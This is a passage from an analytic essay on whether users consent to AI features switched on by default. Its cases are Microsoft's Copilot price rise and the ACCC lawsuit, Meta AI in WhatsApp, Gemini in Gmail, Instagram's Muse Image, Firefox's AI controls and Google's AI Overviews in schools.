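Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025. It illustrated its case with an example subscriber. On 19 April 2024 she bought a year of the Personal plan for A$109 and turned on automatic renewal. On 31 October Microsoft announced in a blog post that existing subscribers would pay more from their next renewal. On 9 January 2025 it emailed her that her plan was gaining AI features and that the yearly price would rise to A$159. It emailed her again on 13 April to say that it would charge her this amount unless she cancelled at least two days before 19 April, which gave her four days. She did nothing, and Microsoft renewed her plan at the higher price. The yearly price of the Family plan, which up to six people can share, rose from A$139 to A$179.

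Neither email mentioned the Classic plan, which offered the apps and storage she already had, without Copilot, for the old price of A$109. To learn about it, she would have had to open the subscriptions page of her account and select "Cancel subscription". The next page would have offered her Classic. Microsoft's support instructions give the same route, so the two sides don't dispute where the plan was.

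She had other ways to avoid Copilot, each with a drawback:

| What she could do | Price | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to Classic | A$109 a year | Might not get new features |
| Keep her plan and turn Copilot off | A$159 a year | Pays for an assistant she has turned off |
| Buy Office 2024 outright | One payment | Works on one computer, with no online storage or upgrades |
| Cancel | Nothing | Loses the apps and the storage |

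People can turn Copilot off in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but Microsoft notes that they can't turn off the Copilot features in Designer, Notepad or Paint. On the Family plan, only the subscription owner gets the AI features in the main apps, so a household of six pays A$40 more for an assistant that five members can't use in those apps.

The example subscriber's silence does not meet Simmons's conditions for consent, because she knew how to cancel everything but not how to refuse Copilot alone. If she stayed because she thought cancelling was her only alternative, and cancelling would have done her serious harm, she resembles the cannery worker who doesn't know that the shop is hiring. Cancelling would not seriously harm someone who writes a few letters a year, but it might come close for someone who runs a household's accounts and stores its photographs in the subscription. Gina Cass-Gottlieb,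 who chairs the ACCC, called the apps "essential in many people's lives" and said the bundle had few substitutes.

### Microsoft's apology and its defence

The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million Australian customers by telling them they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. It also alleges that Microsoft deliberately avoided mentioning the Classic plan to keep more people on the more expensive plans. It is seeking penalties, an injunction and redress for customers. If all 2.7 million renewed for one year at the annual prices, they would together pay A$108 million to A$135 million more than on Classic.

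Microsoft (2025) apologised on 6 November, ten days after the ACCC filed its case. It acknowledged that it could have been clearer about Classic, the plan without AI, "with subscribers, not just to those who opted to cancel". It emailed subscribers a description of both plans, including the information its earlier emails had left out, and offered to refund the price difference to recipients who moved to Classic by the end of 2025. But the Copilot plan remained the default. The email listed it first and said that subscribers who wanted it need not do anything, so those who missed this email too kept paying for Copilot.

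An apology is not an admission of breaking the law, and Microsoft is contesting the case. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an Australian law firm's analysis from July, describes the defence that Microsoft has filed. Microsoft admits that it raised the prices and that the two emails and the October blog post did not mention Classic. It denies that this misled anyone, for three main reasons:

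- Subscribers buy software that keeps changing, so a new feature is part of what they signed up for. Copilot is a brand name for many such features, which Microsoft does not accept was a separate product inserted into the plan.
- Classic was a temporary "retention offer" for people who were about to leave. It was a lesser product that would get no further AI updates and that Microsoft would eventually withdraw.
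- The emails told subscribers where to manage their plans, and a blog post and a support article in January 2025 did mention Classic.

The court has not yet decided between these accounts. Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty, because Australian courts ask what overall impression a message would give an ordinary reader, and a message that lists someone's choices but omits a cheaper one can be a misleading half-truth. The defence based on retention offers is also hard to reconcile with the apology, in which Microsoft regretted telling only the people who had started to cancel. The January articles appeared three months before the example subscriber's renewal, but an email that seems to list all her options gives her no reason to look for more.

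The argument about subscriptions matters most for consent. People who subscribe to software agree in advance to some changes, such as security fixes, without expecting a separate request for each one. But that agreement covers only the kinds of change they could have had in mind when they made it. Apart from currency adjustments, Microsoft had not raised these prices since it introduced the plans in Australia in about 2013 and 2014. Microsoft cites this in its favour, but the stable prices also make it harder to argue that subscribers expected to pay 46% more for an assistant that did not exist when many of them joined.

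### Why renewing is weak evidence of wanting Copilot

Bundling means selling several products together for one price. In *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (1976), the economists William Adams and Janet Yellen distinguished pure bundling, where customers can buy only the package, from mixed bundling, where they can also buy the products separately. The distinction helps show what a company can learn from a customer's renewal.

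Let *W* be the most that a subscriber would pay for a year of the old plan, and *C* the most that she would pay to add Copilot. If she thinks that her only alternative is to cancel, she renews when

*W* + *C* ≥ $159.

If she knows that she can have the old plan for A$109, she takes Copilot only when

*C* ≥ $50.

Suppose that *W* is A$200 and *C* is A$10. She renews because she is still A$51 better off than with nothing, though on Classic she would have been A$91 better off. Her renewal shows only that she would rather pay for Copilot than lose Word. These figures are invented, but the point holds for any large *W*. The more someone depends on a product, the less we can infer from her decision to keep it about what she thinks of an addition.

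Microsoft sold a mixed bundle, since subscribers could choose the Classic plan without Copilot, but according to the ACCC it described a pure bundle, as if Copilot came with every plan. Companies in many industries save their best prices for customers who threaten to leave, and a customer who never haggles over a phone contract loses only money. The Australian subscribers also got an AI assistant, and Microsoft cannot treat their payment as agreement to the assistant if they never learned that they could pay less and go without it.

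### Investigations in Italy and Britain

Two European authorities opened cases about the same plans in the summer of 2026. One of them, the Italian Competition Authority (2026), announced on 26 June that it was investigating how Microsoft had told customers about the price rise. It suspects that Microsoft gave the information in fragments and did not make clear that the service now included Copilot and Designer, an AI image tool. It is also concerned that Microsoft moved people to the more expensive plan by default unless they withdrew. Microsoft told Reuters that it was committed to complying with Italian consumer law and would cooperate (*Italy regulator probes Microsoft over 'Microsoft 365' price hike*).

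In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 27 July into whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading, and whether customers had the key facts about each plan and its price. The CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), the official case page, states that readers should not assume Microsoft has broken the law. The CMA planned to gather evidence until December and publish an update by the end of the year. Neither authority had announced a finding when it opened its case.

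The Italian case could have broader consequences than the Australian and British ones, which are about what Microsoft told people. A clear email would have addressed most of the complaint in those two cases. The Italian authority also suspects an "aggressive" practice, which EU consumer law defines as one that impairs a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. A finding on that ground might limit the use of defaults even where the company has explained them. The authority has not yet made a finding, and it ties its suspicion to how Microsoft communicated the change.

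### Why people stay on WhatsApp

A messaging app becomes more useful to a person as more people she knows use it. Economists call this a network effect, and it makes the app hard to leave even when a rival is free and just as good.

Suppose that a woman has *n* contacts on WhatsApp and can reach *m* of them through another app. Being able to reach each contact is worth *v* to her, and getting away from Meta AI is worth *b*. Leaving WhatsApp makes sense for her only if

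*b* > *v* × (*n* − *m*).

If a WhatsApp user has 100 contacts and can reach 20 of them elsewhere, she will leave only if she wants to avoid Meta AI more than she wants to stay in touch with the other 80. Those 80 may all feel as she does, but each faces the same choice, so they can all remain on an app they would gladly leave together. Leaving is even harder for people in groups. A parent who wants to move her child's class group to another app has to persuade every other parent, and she needs WhatsApp until the last one agrees. She can install a second app for the contacts who have it, but she still needs WhatsApp for the rest.

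EU law has begun to weaken this effect. The Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, requires Meta to let people on other messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp users. In November 2025 Meta announced the first two such services, BirdyChat and Haiket. If this worked with every app, *m* would approach *n* and people would lose little by leaving. But WhatsApp users have to turn the feature on before outsiders can reach them. This protects their right to refuse, but it makes someone who leaves WhatsApp depend on each of their contacts to change a setting.

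### From Meta AI's prominence to rivals' access

The competition cases against Meta began with its decision to give WhatsApp users an assistant they had not asked for. In Europe, Meta had added a Meta AI button to the chat screen and put the assistant in the app's search bar. In July 2025 the Italian authority opened an investigation into whether Meta had abused a dominant position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp and giving it "greater prominence than competing services" (Italian Competition Authority, *Meta AI*, 2025). A company can use a dominant product to win customers for a second one, regardless of the second product's quality.

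On 15 October Meta introduced new terms that barred rival general-purpose assistants from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. Before that, a person could message a rival company's assistant much as she would message a shop. In November the Italian authority widened its case to cover the new terms. *Italy expands antitrust action against Meta over WhatsApp AI tools*, in National Technology News, reports that the wider case also covered new Meta AI features in the app. In December the authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy while the investigation continued, but the order did not change the placement of the Meta AI button.

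The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month. In March 2026 Meta let the rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October. It did so because it considered that "at first sight" Meta has dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023 and is abusing that position (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The interim order protects competition during the investigation and is not a final finding that Meta broke the law.

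The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal, calling the order "regulatory overreach" that subsidises its rivals. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the full decision, which applies for up to three years. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressures justified the ban, that the fees had restored meaningful access and that rivals did not need WhatsApp to reach people. If people can easily find an assistant outside WhatsApp, as the last argument implies, those who want Meta AI can find it there too, and building it into everyone's messaging app is harder to justify as a service to them.

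Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said that the order preserved people's choice of assistant "without that decision being made for them". This is true of rival assistants, which a person sees only if she starts a chat with one. But Meta still decides whether Meta AI comes with the app. Under the order, she may use Meta AI, a rival or several assistants at once, but Meta does not have to let her remove Meta AI.

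### When someone else in the chat uses Meta AI

BBC News reported in *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off* (2025) that WhatsApp users could ignore Meta AI but not remove it. Its button stayed even if they deleted their chat with it. WhatsApp called the assistant entirely optional, in the sense that users did not have to press the button.

This defence has some force, because a company may generally rearrange the buttons in its own app without asking users. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that only the people in the chat can read them, and it says that Meta AI receives only what people send or share with it. A woman who never chooses to use Meta AI loses some screen space and may occasionally send it a question when she meant to search for an old message. This is irritating, but much less serious than having an assistant read her conversations.

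But her friends can use it. In a group chat, anyone can type "@Meta AI" and a question, which goes to Meta. WhatsApp says that the other messages in the chat stay encrypted, but the question itself may be about her. If her brother asks Meta AI how to reply to a sister who has just lost her job, Meta receives news that she meant for her family. Her brother is the user, and his decision to share the news is not consent from her, the affected person.

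WhatsApp has tools that narrow this gap. In April 2025 it introduced Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting for individual chats that stops participants from using the chat's messages with AI features. Later that year it began to offer summaries of unread messages, which send other people's words to an AI model. It left the summaries off by default and built them to run in a sealed computing environment that it says neither Meta nor WhatsApp can see into. These protections are real, but the sister has to know about the first one, and her brother can still retype her news into any chatbot.

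A woman's brother could always have repeated her WhatsApp messages to a neighbour, and no messaging company can prevent that. An assistant inside the chat makes repeating them easier and gives them to a company, which may keep them. Removing the assistant's button from her phone would not stop her brother from sharing her messages this way. Wider access for rival assistants doesn't stop him either, and it gives him more companies to share them with.

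### The case for building assistants in

Microsoft says it added Copilot in response to demand for advanced AI tools. A built-in assistant has advantages over a separate one, because it can work on the open document and may prove useful to people who would never look for an AI product. Word processors added spelling checkers in much the same way, and few people now wish Microsoft had asked them first. Keeping two versions of a product also costs money, and requiring express consent for every addition would give customers more requests like the cookie banners they have learned to click away.

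These are good reasons to let companies improve their products without asking about every change. They support putting an assistant where people can find and try it, and perhaps turning it on for a while. They do much less to justify making it impossible to remove, since someone who has tried an assistant and doesn't want it gains nothing from its presence. The cost of a second version is also a weak objection for Microsoft. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Classic Explained* notes that Classic subscribers install the same software as everyone else, and the apps show or hide features according to the customer's licence.

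### Whether the law secures a product without an assistant

Consumer law, as the Australian and British authorities are using it, requires Microsoft to be truthful about the options it offers, but not to keep offering them. New customers already can't buy Classic, and the ACCC warns that the plans and prices are "entirely in Microsoft's control". Suppose Microsoft withdrew Classic and clearly told every subscriber that the plan now costs A$159, includes Copilot and has no cheaper version. Nobody would be misled, but the example subscriber would be worse off than when Microsoft hid Classic from her, because then she could at least have found it. A duty of loyalty, unlike a duty to inform, would require Microsoft to consider whether the change was good for her.

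The Commission's order to Meta widens the choice of assistants, which helps people who want one. Competition may also help people who don't, if a company tries to attract them with a product that has no AI. But network effects protect WhatsApp from that kind of rival.

Competition law comes closer with its rules on tying. A dominant company may break EU law by refusing to supply one product without another. The Commission has to show that the two are separate products, that customers can't get the first without the second, and that the tie shuts out competitors. The company may then try to justify the tie. Microsoft's argument that Copilot is a brand for evolving features and not a distinct product would also help it in a tying case.

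Two earlier cases show what such an order can achieve. In 2004 the Commission required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same price as for the full version, and hardly anyone bought it. In September 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's legally binding promise to sell its office suites for businesses without Teams, its meeting and chat program, at a lower price. The second remedy is better because customers who decline the extra product no longer pay for it, and it could serve as a model for Copilot. Britain may be moving towards similar powers. The CMA's *business software and cloud services* (2026) records a proposed decision, on 16 October, to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA set rules for Microsoft's conduct in that market. The CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*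 (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. The case does not cover the home plans.

Even a successful tying case would protect people who want no assistant only incidentally. The rules against tying are meant to stop a dominant company from shutting out competitors, so they don't help where the company isn't dominant or the assistant has no rivals to harm. A discount would not help WhatsApp users either, since they pay no fee. They lack a switch that removes the assistant from the app, like the one Mozilla has built into its Firefox browser. None of the orders against Meta so far requires it to provide one.

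## Default settings in Gmail, Instagram and Firefox

Unlike WhatsApp, Firefox lets users switch off its AI features, but almost nobody has done so. Google and Meta have also turned on AI features in Gmail and Instagram for people who never asked for them, though users can turn them off. Many users of each product have done nothing, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are willing.

### Why people keep the setting they are given

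The best-known evidence on defaults comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company's retirement savings plan. New employees originally had to sign up, but from April 1998 the company enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. Among employees with similar lengths of service, 49% took part under the old arrangement and 86% under the new one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 37 in every 100 employees would have stayed out under the old arrangement but taken part under the new one. We can't tell from their enrolment alone whether they wanted a pension.

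The company also had to choose a savings rate and a fund for the new members, and it picked 3% of pay and a low-risk money-market fund. Most automatically enrolled members kept both, a combination hardly anyone had chosen before. Some would probably have saved more if they had had to decide for themselves.

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. If people are otherwise evenly split on an option, an effect of that size means about 63% end up with it when it is the default and 37% when it isn't. The results varied widely, and in two studies people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

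Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep default settings. Changing a setting takes effort, even if only to find the menu. People may also read a default as advice from whoever chose it. And they may treat it as something they already have, a reference point from which any change feels like a loss. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects where the default implied an endorsement or served as a reference point, but no similar pattern for effort. Madrian and Shea found evidence for endorsement among employees hired under the old arrangement. These employees still had to pick their own fund, but those who joined the plan after the change were more likely to pick the new default fund.

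None of these explanations makes silence a good sign of consent. If a person keeps the default because changing it takes effort, she may still object to it, but not enough to take the trouble. If she takes the default as advice, her silence is only as reliable as that advice, which may serve the company better than her. If the default is her reference point, she may sincerely want to keep the feature, but the company created that preference by turning the feature on, so it can't use the preference to justify turning it on.

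### Gemini in Gmail

Gmail's "smart features" setting lets Google analyse a person's messages to provide conveniences such as suggested replies. In 2025 Google put Gemini, its AI model, under the same setting, according to *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default* (Brinkmann, 2025).

Two Google users sued the company in a California federal court on 11 November 2025 (Thele v. Google). They alleged that Google used to ask people to opt in to Gemini, but secretly turned it on by default in Gmail, Chat (messaging) and Meet (video calls) around 10 October. They said this let Gemini track private communications without users' knowledge and broke several laws, including California's law against eavesdropping.

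Google publicly answered similar accusations ten days later, after a YouTuber's warning about Gmail had reached millions of people. "We have not changed anyone's settings," it said in a statement reported in PPC Land's *Gmail denies changing AI data settings amid user privacy backlash*. It added that smart features had existed for years and that it did not train Gemini on the content of people's email.

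Much of the complaint could be valid even if Google's statement is accurate. Suppose a woman turned on smart features in 2021 because she liked suggested replies. In late 2025 her setting had not changed, but it now also allowed Gemini to work on her mail. Consent has to be specific, and her agreement to suggested replies did not cover an assistant that Google had not yet built.

The setting confused specialists too. The security company Malwarebytes had to correct its own article about it, Malwarebytes' *[Correction] Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features*. For organisations that use its office software, Google says that smart features are off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, and on everywhere else. Brinkmann found them on in one of his own accounts despite Google's assurance about the EU. To opt out fully, users must change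 the setting in two places, and they lose older convenience features as well as Gemini. Since even security writers struggled to establish what the setting does, an ordinary user's decision to leave it unchanged is weak evidence of consent.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026. It argued that the plaintiffs had not alleged "that any specific communication of theirs was ever accessed", as quoted in Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Judge Noel Wise agreed on 7 July and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint.

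The ruling depended on a rule about who may sue. Under Article III of the US Constitution, federal courts decide only real disputes, so a plaintiff must show that the defendant has concretely harmed her or is about to. The Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), where a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or serious criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to businesses could claim damages for the false mark. The others could not, because they couldn't show that the agency had sent the damaging entry in their files to anyone.

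The Gmail plaintiffs' case had a similar gap. They listed financial, medical and employment information that Gemini "could have" found, but Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, reports that they did not identify any personal data it had actually accessed or used. The judge noted that they had not seen signs of such use either, for example in targeted advertisements.

There is a good reason for this rule. If the ability to do harm were enough, anyone with an account could sue over almost any feature. But the rule is hard to meet for people who complain that a company acted without their knowledge. A search of someone's mail may leave no trace that she would notice. Google has the records of what Gemini has read, and plaintiffs generally can't demand such records until their case survives a motion to dismiss.

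The judge also refused to consider an order against Google, because the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by disabling the feature. But the plaintiffs' complaint was that Google should have asked before turning it on, and being able to turn it off later does not address that. Only the account holder can disable the feature, so someone who writes to a friend on Gmail from another email provider cannot stop Gemini from processing her email.

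The judge did not decide whether users who left the setting alone had consented, and the case continued. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that the plaintiffs had filed an amended complaint accusing Google of letting Gemini scan emails, messages and video chats by default while presenting it as opt-in. On 1 December another group of lawyers sued Google in Texas on behalf of American students and parents. According to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), they want the court to order Google to disable the AI features in its education products, and they claim psychological, educational and economic harm as well as loss of privacy.

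### Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

On the day of the Gmail ruling, Meta released an image generator called Muse Image. Someone using Meta AI could type "@" and the name of any adult's public Instagram account, and the model would use that person's photographs to make a new picture. Meta included every public account by default and did not tell people when someone used their photographs. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* recounts that a reporter for the technology site CNET put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, and the colleague did not know until someone told her.

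People could refuse by opening "Sharing and reuse" in Instagram's settings and turning off two switches, one for posts and one for reels. But Meta was still rolling out the AI switch when it released the tool, according to MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026), so some people may have been included before they could opt out. The setting's label also covered older kinds of reuse that a person might be happy to allow, such as remixing someone's video. Making the account private would also have worked, but that is a poor option for a photographer or a shop that finds its customers on Instagram.

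The actors' union SAG-AFTRA quickly told its members and everyone else on Instagram to opt out, and called anything less than "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable, as Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported for Reuters in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. A large talent agency and the campaign group Public Citizen also objected. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*. Those protections matter, but they don't address the objection, because CNET's reporter could still make the pirate picture, which was not violent, sexual or defamatory, without asking.

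Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, a little over three days after announcing it (Meta, 2026). The company said it had wanted to give people control over whether others could reference their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark". Public protest protected even people who had never heard of Muse Image, which individual settings could not do. It helped that some of the people objecting were famous, and few groups of users have a union to represent them.

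Opting out did not remove pictures that others had already made. Android Authority reported that Instagram would keep them even if the person turned off both switches and made her account private. The law firm CMS says it is still unclear whether Meta would keep or delete such pictures, and Meta's notice withdrawing the feature doesn't mention them.

### Unforeseeable uses and late withdrawal

Nobody can list in advance what a generative system will make from a person's material. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the "scope problem", and it applies to Muse Image as it does to the voice actor's recordings. Someone with a public account has agreed to let strangers see her holiday photographs. Meta took her silence as permission for those strangers to use the photographs in any prompt its rules allowed. Even if Meta had asked her, it could not have told her what those prompts would be.

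Pistilli and Trevelin's "temporality problem" is partly that the actor's recordings are difficult to withdraw from a trained model. The developer may also keep training and changing the model until its uses are far from those the person agreed to. People post the model's output online, where developers collect it to train other models. Pistilli and Trevelin call this gradual weakening of the link between the original permission and later uses "consent decay."

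These difficulties are much worse for training than for the way Muse Image used tagged accounts, because a company can stop looking up someone's photographs when another user tags her. Meta's system had to identify the account to make the picture, so Meta could have recorded which accounts were used in which pictures and deleted those pictures when a person opted out. It could not have deleted copies that people had already downloaded, but it chose to keep the rest. A company that wants to rely on opt-outs could at least delete the pictures it still holds.

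Researchers have looked for ways to remove data from a trained system without retraining all of it. Pistilli and Trevelin discuss a method called SISA, in which developers divide the training data into shards, train a separate part of the system on each, and combine the results. To remove one photograph, developers retrain only the part that used it. With twenty shards, that is about a twentieth of the work. But someone who has posted two hundred photographs may have some in every shard, so removing them all may mean retraining every part. The method also can't withdraw pictures that the system has already produced.

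Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which consent helps create systems that later narrow the person's choices. Someone who shares her financial history may help build the model that refuses her a loan, and synthetic pictures of her may change how others see her. This argument is weaker than the other two, because people are allowed to make choices that limit them later, such as publishing a frank memoir, and we don't usually call their consent invalid. But the risk of such limits is a good reason not to infer that someone chose them because she left a setting unchanged.

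Companies can ask for more specific permission. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, people had to record themselves before anyone could put their likeness in a video. They could choose who was allowed to use it, see the videos that included them, and delete those videos. They were agreeing to something specific and could change their minds later, though they still had to trust OpenAI and could not delete copies saved elsewhere.

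### Firefox's little-used switch

Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, describes a backlash that began when he became chief executive of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and talked about bringing AI into the browser. He responded by speeding up work on AI Controls, a settings page that lets people turn off individual AI features or all of them. In the months after launch, about 1% of users turned everything off and 3% turned off particular features. He does not say how many users these percentages are based on or exactly what period they cover.

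The other users may be content with Firefox's AI features, or an unused button may simply not bother them. The first explanation has some support, since the people who did change settings were selective. They were more likely to turn off features that felt like generative AI, and most people found value in things like translation. But the AI features are optional, so a person who never opens the chatbot loses very little by leaving it available.

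Inertia and ignorance could explain the figures just as well. Let *p* be the share of users who would rather have all AI off, *k* the share of those who know about the switch, and *a* the share of those who know about it and bother to use it. Mozilla observed only the product:

*p* × *k* × *a* = 1%.

The data are consistent with 1% of users objecting, if everyone who objects knows about the switch and uses it. They are also consistent with 20% objecting, if only a quarter of those who object know about the switch and a fifth of those use it. Defaults can also suppress acceptance, since almost nobody would tick the empty boxes on the cookie banners to allow tracking. If the inaction of about 96% of Firefox users counts as approval of AI, then leaving those boxes empty should count as near-universal rejection of tracking.

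Some objectors may also have left before Mozilla could count them, since the backlash came before the switch and changing browsers is easy. But Firefox attracts people who care about privacy, which should raise the share of objectors. If Mozilla used the technical data that Firefox sends back to it, the figures leave out people who have turned off that reporting, and I expect them to dislike built-in AI more than most.

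Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI. He cites a Pew survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. He thinks people mainly want to be able to opt out, whether or not they do. That seems right as far as consent is concerned, provided they know the option exists. Under Simmons's conditions, silence from users who don't know about the switch isn't consent, so the share of users who know about it is a more useful figure than the share who have used it.

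### An experiment to separate the explanations

Mozilla could learn much more the next time it adds an AI feature, by randomly assigning existing users to four groups before the release:

| Group | Feature at the start | What users see |
|---|---|---|
| A | On | Nothing |
| B | On | A short notice with a button to turn it off |
| C | Off | The same notice with a button to turn it on |
| D | Not yet set | A question they must answer, with "on" and "off" equally prominent |

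If ignorance explains the inaction, many more people should turn the feature off in group B than in group A. Comparing B with C measures the default's effect when everyone has seen a notice and can change the setting with one click. If people acted only on their preferences, about the same share of each group would end up with the feature on. Group D gives the best estimate of what people would choose without a default. If nearly all of them choose "on", contentment largely explains the inaction. Mozilla should vary which answer comes first, since position alone may have affected the answers in some of the cookie-banner experiments.

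After a month, Mozilla would ask everyone group D's question. If people who have had the feature are keener on it than people who haven't, the likely reasons are that they have discovered it is useful or that they are reluctant to give up something they have. Usage data would help to distinguish these, because someone who wants to keep the feature but never used it probably hasn't discovered that it is useful.

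To detect objectors who leave, Mozilla would have to count everyone it originally assigned and check whether more people in groups A and B stopped using Firefox than in group C. The experiment can't detect objectors who left before it began. To learn about them, Mozilla would need to survey former users, who are hard to find.

Mozilla would need only about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% in the share who turn the feature off. Google and Meta could run the same test on a tiny fraction of their users.

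### Features that start on and features that ask first

There are good reasons to turn some features on without asking. Spam filters examine everyone's incoming mail, but email would be close to unusable without them, and many people who benefit would never have looked for the setting. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* presents its new summaries and writing help as the next step after AI-powered spam blocking, for an inbox that now receives more mail than ever. If most people keep whatever settings they are given, making a feature opt-in also means that some people who would have liked it never find it.

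The argument can be made more exact. Let *s* be the share of people who would want a feature if they understood it, *G* what one of them loses by not having it, and *L* what each of the others loses by having it. If hardly anyone changes the setting, starting with the feature on does less harm when

*s* × *G* > (1 − *s*) × *L*.

For spam filtering, *s* is close to one and *L* is small, so it passes. Browser translation probably passes too. An assistant that reads private correspondence is harder to judge, because *L* may be trivial for one person and large for a doctor or a journalist with confidential sources.

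Muse Image does badly on this test, so the case for helpful defaults does not support it. Automatic pension enrolment was meant to benefit the employees who were enrolled, but Meta's default let other people use an account owner's photographs for their own amusement. The owner was an affected person but gained little, so *G* was close to zero for most people, while *L* included the risk of humiliation or impersonation.

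Even when the inequality favours starting with a feature on, the company has shown only that the default is good for people, not that they agreed to it. The company should be willing to publish its evidence for *s* and to change the default if that evidence is poor.

The first argument for opt-in is that it makes the company do the work rather than each user. A company that must ask has good reason to explain the feature well, and it can reach all its users. Under opt-out, each person has to discover the feature, work out what it does and find the switch. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, exists largely because this work is too much for most people to do alone. Opt-in also gives the company much better evidence of permission.

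The main objection to asking people to opt in is that more requests would add to consent fatigue. Many features don't need a separate request, because using them can itself be the opt-in. Someone who presses "Translate this page" has asked for a translation and doesn't need a banner. This doesn't work for features that have to run in the background, such as Google's planned AI Inbox, which ranks messages partly by working out from their content who matters to the user. For these, a company could require a single yes or no when it introduces the feature. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll et al., 2009) found that enrolment in a firm's pension plan was 28 percentage points higher when new employees had to decide whether to join than when they had to sign up unprompted. So requiring a choice need not leave a useful feature unused.

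Large companies also cannot easily say that regional defaults are impractical, since they already maintain them. Google's settings vary by region, and *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) reports that Meta began using people's conversations with its AI tools to personalise advertising in December 2025, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Users elsewhere could not opt out. However, LinkedIn extended AI training to Europeans' profiles and public posts with only an opt-out, so strict privacy law does not always lead companies to ask for consent first.

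The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters most when companies use people's data to train AI models. EFF argues that people should always be able to opt out of training, a modest demand that many companies still don't meet. But a person who finds the setting a year late protects only what she writes from then on, and the company may be unable to remove her earlier writing from models it has already trained.

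## AI answers in Google Search and deference to them

Gmail users can turn Gemini off if they find both settings, but Google Search has no such switch. For many queries, Google now puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the links, even though many users only want links. A second feature, AI Mode, answers in a conversation. Google counts more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026).

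The main worry about AI answers in search, unlike AI in Gmail and Instagram, is what people come to believe rather than what a company does with their data. Deference here therefore means accepting a system's output.

### What a searcher can switch off

Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes AI Overviews as a core feature that users cannot turn off. After running a search, people can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links, but it also hides features they may want, such as boxes of basic facts about a person or place. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, reported in October that workarounds could avoid much of the AI but none was perfect. When AI Overviews reached France in July, L'Internaute's *AI Overviews* (2026) told readers they could disable the feature. This conflicts with Google's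 help page, unless L'Internaute meant the filter or France has a control that the page omits.

An adult at home can also switch to another search engine, such as DuckDuckGo, which lets people turn off its AI answers. Most adults can therefore avoid Google Search in practice, and more of them probably use it out of habit than out of need.

Pupils have less choice, because schools pick their computers and control what they can open. On 3 November 2026 Google announced that it would turn its AI tools off for students unless an administrator turned them on. But Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* that schools cannot disable AI Overviews or AI Mode, so a school that keeps all AI off will also lose Google Search from early 2027. Google called this "more choice, not less". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who had suspended generative AI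 for a year in the city's public schools through eighth grade, accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into schools.

Google also promised that the AI in school searches would guide students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers, according to *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026). That may make the feature better for learning, but a school still can't refuse it and keep the ordinary search links. Parents also have to accept the AI or give up Search at home. A Google spokesman told Education Week (2026) that "parents have controls to turn Search off".

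Los Angeles got around the policy by blocking AI Overviews with another company's filter, according to *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns* (Bonggolto, 2026). By 1 December, opposition was growing among school district leaders and policymakers, according to *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026).

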